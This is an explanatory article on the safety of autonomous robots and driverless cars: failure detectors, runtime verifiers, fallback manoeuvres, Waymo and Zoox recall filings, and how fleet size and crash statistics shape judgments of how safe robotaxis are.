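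On a real arm running π0, SAFE and SAFECAST both had lower F1 scores than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores well because F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting success, and its F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The rule would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. But the detectors' low scores show that they missed many failures, gave many false alarms, or both. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still do badly under changes unlike those they added.

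### Checking the plan instead of the model

A robot that can detect when a particular plan is dangerous doesn't have to know whether its model is failing. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a learned planner that also has some hand-written selection rules. At each step, each planner proposes a path. A separate verifier projects all other road users forward at their current speed and direction, and rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. The system then scores the remaining paths for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the one with the highest score. If the verifier rejects both paths, the car makes an emergency stop.

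On nuPlan's Val14 scenarios, with traffic that reacts to the car, the results were:

| System | Collisions it caused | Scenarios with zero score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive with the verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The verifier prevented most of the collisions, while the second planner mainly improved driving quality. Ten of the 16 remaining collisions came from faults in the benchmark, such as starting positions from which no planner could have avoided a crash. Four came from the verifier's assumption of constant speed and from perception noise. A simple prediction model can therefore be a useful check on a complex one, but its usefulness depends on how accurately it forecasts the next two seconds.

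Having two planners helped less than it would have if they had failed independently. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If these rejections were independent, both paths would be rejected in about 0.002% of steps. Both were actually rejected in 0.12% (197 of 166,806 steps), about 70 times as often. The same scenes are evidently hard for both planners. Still, when one path failed the check, the other usually passed, so the car could continue without an emergency stop.

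In unfamiliar interPlan scenarios, such as roads blocked by crashed cars, the combined system scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive and 42.7 for PDM-Closed. More than half of its gain over FlowDrive comes from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic, where the combined system scored about the same as PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed scored points there by driving safely in the wrong lane, so this part of the gain may not reflect better driving. In the crashed-car scenarios, the combined system scored 29.8 while both planners scored zero on their own, but there were only ten such scenarios.

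Waymo says its driverless taxis use a similar arrangement, in which a separate safety system checks every proposed path. The company calls this safety system a "hard backstop" and considers it essential because the decisions of a purely end-to-end system are hard to inspect.

Waymo's account gives no figures for how often the layer blocks a path or how many of the blocked paths would have been safe. Because the layer uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning, some situations may be unfamiliar to it too. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the driving system it checks. If both learned from similar data, they could fail together, as the two planners in *Mosaic* often did.

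### What if stopping is dangerous?

A collision check doesn't help a car that is safe but stuck. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), conventional safety checks missed faulty high-level commands in simulation because each command was safe at the time but made the trip impossible to complete. Rejecting such commands early improved the results only when the car also had an effective way to recover.

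Many systems have little to fall back on except braking. In an emergency, *Mosaic* brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², and its verifier doesn't check this manoeuvre. *AutoAgent0* (2026) first searches for a recovery manoeuvre that passes its safety check, but if it finds none, it also brakes, with no assurance from the check that braking is safe. Scores can make braking look safer than it is. Le Large and colleagues, for example, counted only collisions that their car caused, which would normally exclude a driver hitting it from behind after a needless stop.

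Whether braking is a reasonable last resort depends on where the car is and what is around it. It makes sense on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of an ambulance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead describes the goal as reaching a minimal risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder. The car must stay within safe states until it reaches that condition, and then remain in it.

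To reach a safe place to stop, the car has to drive with a system that may be faulty. If the nearest safe place is 300 metres away and the car slows to 36 km/h, it needs another 30 seconds of forecasts. A planning-based predictor is well suited to this because it can be somewhat inaccurate without causing harm if the car drives slowly and leaves large gaps. But it still needs the positions of other vehicles, so it doesn't help if the cameras have failed. The fallback has to work without whichever part has broken down. *Contingency Planning* warns that the logic for handing over control between backup systems can itself fail.

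A robot arm can usually stop more safely than a car, but stopping may be unsafe if the arm is holding a pan of hot water or pressing someone's hand against a table. *SAFE* suggests backing up or asking for help instead. If the arm is trapping a hand, it would have to move away, and the person can't wait for someone to answer a request for help.

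## What has gone wrong with driverless cars on public roads?

Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than ten American cities. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars has to file a public recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may drive. In four reports filed between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox left the field for the cause of the defect blank, though they gave a cause under another heading in two of them.

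### School buses in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could move off while waiting for a school bus. Its software already had features to keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move out of the way.

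The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo knows of 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Its engineers found the problem in October while looking into a rise in school-bus violations. The company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying still for a flashing bus over getting out of another vehicle's way, so a wrong prediction should do less harm.

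A new method of predicting intentions triggered a failure that didn't occur with the old one, in a situation familiar to American drivers. Waymo presumably judged the new method better overall before releasing it, and a fault that appears only beside a stopped school bus would barely change an average over millions of miles. But it's unclear from the filing whether either method was a neural network, and the failure also depended on the rule about not blocking buses.

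NHTSA is still examining whether the update worked. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one where a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five came in November, after Waymo's software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the final version yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. Later incidents are harder to explain this way. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of the recall on 9 November 2026 and noted that most of the incidents had happened after the rollout. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation, but 12 citations in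 seven weeks followed by none in about eight months suggests that later changes helped.

At least one of the later incidents began differently, with a wrong answer from a remote worker. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a January morning in Austin when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped correctly and requested help, as a cautious fallback should, so a fix to its priorities would not have prevented this incident.

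### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 systems off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. That month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits may have been too narrow, since they targeted only faster roads.

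In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The company took its cars off freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning them on 25 June.

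The update did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three followed on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came after Waymo introduced another restriction on 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. A new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

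A second recall filed the same day concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction ahead looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo found that its system didn't reliably keep following an officer's order once the officer was out of view, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. A network that receives only a few seconds of history could easily fail in the same way, because the signal would drop out of its input, though Waymo's software may store such orders differently. The company finished updating the fleet on 6 November and knows of no other collision with this cause.

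### Zoox's two recalls

The clearest published case of a prediction failure is a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car, injuring no one. A crash was possible when a robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph closed in on a car that approached its lane from a driveway and then stopped. The Verge reported that Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction". The company updated its software about a week later and filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) for 270 vehicles.

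This scene is almost the same as the one with the car approaching the stop sign, and the robot's confidence in its forecast affects what it does next. If the forecast gives a 60% chance that the car pulls out and a 40% chance that it stops, the planner may choose a path that is safe either way. If the chances are 99% and 1%, it may prepare only for the car to pull out.

The second recall followed a fire on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox car met heavy smoke that hid an emergency scene with no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with a remote worker's guidance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said that its software might not "detect and respond to heavy smoke", and that it had found no other such event. It updated all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July. Zoox investigated the root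 cause but didn't give it in the filing.

### Which part failed?

The published explanations point to different stages of the driving chain:

| Case | Published explanation | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | changed predictions set off a rule against blocking buses | prediction and planning |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | a remote worker gave the wrong answer | remote assistance, possibly perception |
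| Waymo, flooded road | the car detected the water but didn't stop | planning |
| Waymo, construction zones | wrong priorities and/or failure to recognise the zone | planning, perception or both |
| Waymo, officer's signal | the order lapsed when the officer was hidden | memory of the scene |
| Zoox, car from a driveway | overconfident prediction | prediction |
| Zoox, smoke | the software may not detect and respond to smoke | perception, planning or both |

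The stage in the last column is an inference in most rows, and it doesn't explain why the failure happened. "Failure to recognise the zone" could have happened because the training data had too few zones of that type, a network had learned a shortcut, or someone had written a poor rule. The simulated planners that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested also drove into roadworks when the usual sign or cones were missing. Waymo's cars may have relied on similar cues, but the filing has too little detail to tell.

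These cases also can't show whether end-to-end models fail more often than planning-based ones in rare situations. Waymo's system combines learned models with detailed maps and a separate check on every path, so it isn't a pure end-to-end model. To compare the two approaches, engineers would have to replay the same scenes from the companies' own logs, changing only the predictor.

The known cases are also skewed toward failures that are more likely to be recorded. Austin recorded many school-bus violations partly because at least some of its buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. A robotaxi that hesitates in front of a fire engine at night may leave no public record.

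### Are emergency scenes "edge cases"?

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", he added. Engineers use "edge case" to mean a situation at the limits of what a system can handle, and the term usually implies that the situation is rare. Morrison called the failure to handle emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, which means roughly that a system isn't good enough for its task even when nothing in it has broken.

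Four months later, Waymo attributed its cars' entry into closed freeway lanes to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As with emergencies, the disagreement over roadworks is about whether to count how seldom a car meets such a scene per mile or how often such scenes occur in a city. A driver may go for months without passing a fire, even though a large city's fire service goes out every day.

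The count per mile matters for training, because scenes that take up few miles are also scarce in the recordings. But Morrison's count is better for deciding whether the cars are ready for the road, because a fire crew needs a clear street even if each car rarely meets one. "Unusual" was also a poor description of closed lanes by November, because Waymo had already recalled its cars over 13 similar entries in the spring.

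The letter gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the failures are. It led a member of Congress to introduce a bill that would require emergency hotlines, enforceable performance standards and a way to keep driverless cars out of marked areas, as described in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). It also led NHTSA to start collecting comments for new guidance on how the cars should behave around emergency crews.

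### How a large fleet meets rare events every week

A fleet drives so many miles that it routinely encounters events most people never see. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of a single Waymo car passing a school bus. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other cases.

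The number of cars has since risen from about 3,067 to 4,488. If each car still drives as far as it did then, the fleet now covers

2 million × 4,488 / 3,067 ≈ 2.9 million miles a week

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 240 years to cover that distance. The table compares how often this driver and the fleet would encounter events of different rarity.

| One event every | One driver | The fleet |
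|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | every 8 years | 4 times a day |
| 1 million miles | every 83 years | 3 times a week |
| 10 million miles | every 830 years | every 3 to 4 weeks |
| 100 million miles | every 8,300 years | every 8 months |

A company can lower its failure rate and still have more failures if it puts more cars on the road. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

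The averages in the table don't show that the failures cluster. All 13 spring entries into construction zones happened on three days. The cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one will probably mislead the next, whereas human drivers don't all have the same gap in their knowledge.

A power cut can affect a whole fleet at once. When traffic lights in San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at them and blocked streets. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the company shut down its service, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these figures are less reliable than those in the filings. A blackout can also strain remote assistance, because many cars may ask for advice at the same moment, rather than just one as in Austin. A team that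 copes well on a normal day could then fall far behind.

A company with a large fleet can tell sooner whether a fix has worked. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came at about 1.6 a week. If citations arrived independently and an update changed nothing, the chance of two weeks without one would be about e^(−3.3), or 4%. Zoox has much less data. Its one smoke event came about eight weeks after it released the affected software. If such events happen once every eight weeks on average, there would still be a 37% chance of eight weeks without one after an update that fixed nothing.

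In July 2026, NHTSA gave Zoox permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. At the rate of one smoke event in eight weeks among 105 cars, 2,500 cars would have about three a week. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but a company can't dismiss one event in a small fleet when a larger fleet could have them every week.

### Fewer crashes, new kinds of mistake

None of these failures shows that driverless cars crash more than people do. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, it also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

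Safety comparisons usually set a robotaxi fleet's crashes per mile against an estimate for human drivers. The result depends on how well that estimate matches the roads where the robotaxis drive, because a mile on an empty freeway is easier than a mile in a city centre. Waymo calls its human benchmarks statistically comparable, but it has an interest in the outcome.

Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the comparison. Suppose robotaxis had two over 200 million miles, where human drivers would have had 40. That is a 95% reduction, but with so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to over 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large improvement.

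A robotaxi fleet can have far fewer crashes overall than human drivers and still do worse at one task, so the overall rate can't settle whether the cars handle roadworks well. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 serious crashes, one of them at roadworks, and robotaxis have five over the same distance, three of them at roadworks. The robotaxis then have 95% fewer crashes in total but three times as many at roadworks. Waymo reported no collisions from its closed-lane entries.

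Most of the failures in the recall filings don't appear in crash statistics. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and neither does holding up an ambulance. A crash also isn't always a sign of bad driving. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, or might have slowed down earlier on seeing other children and a crossing guard nearby.
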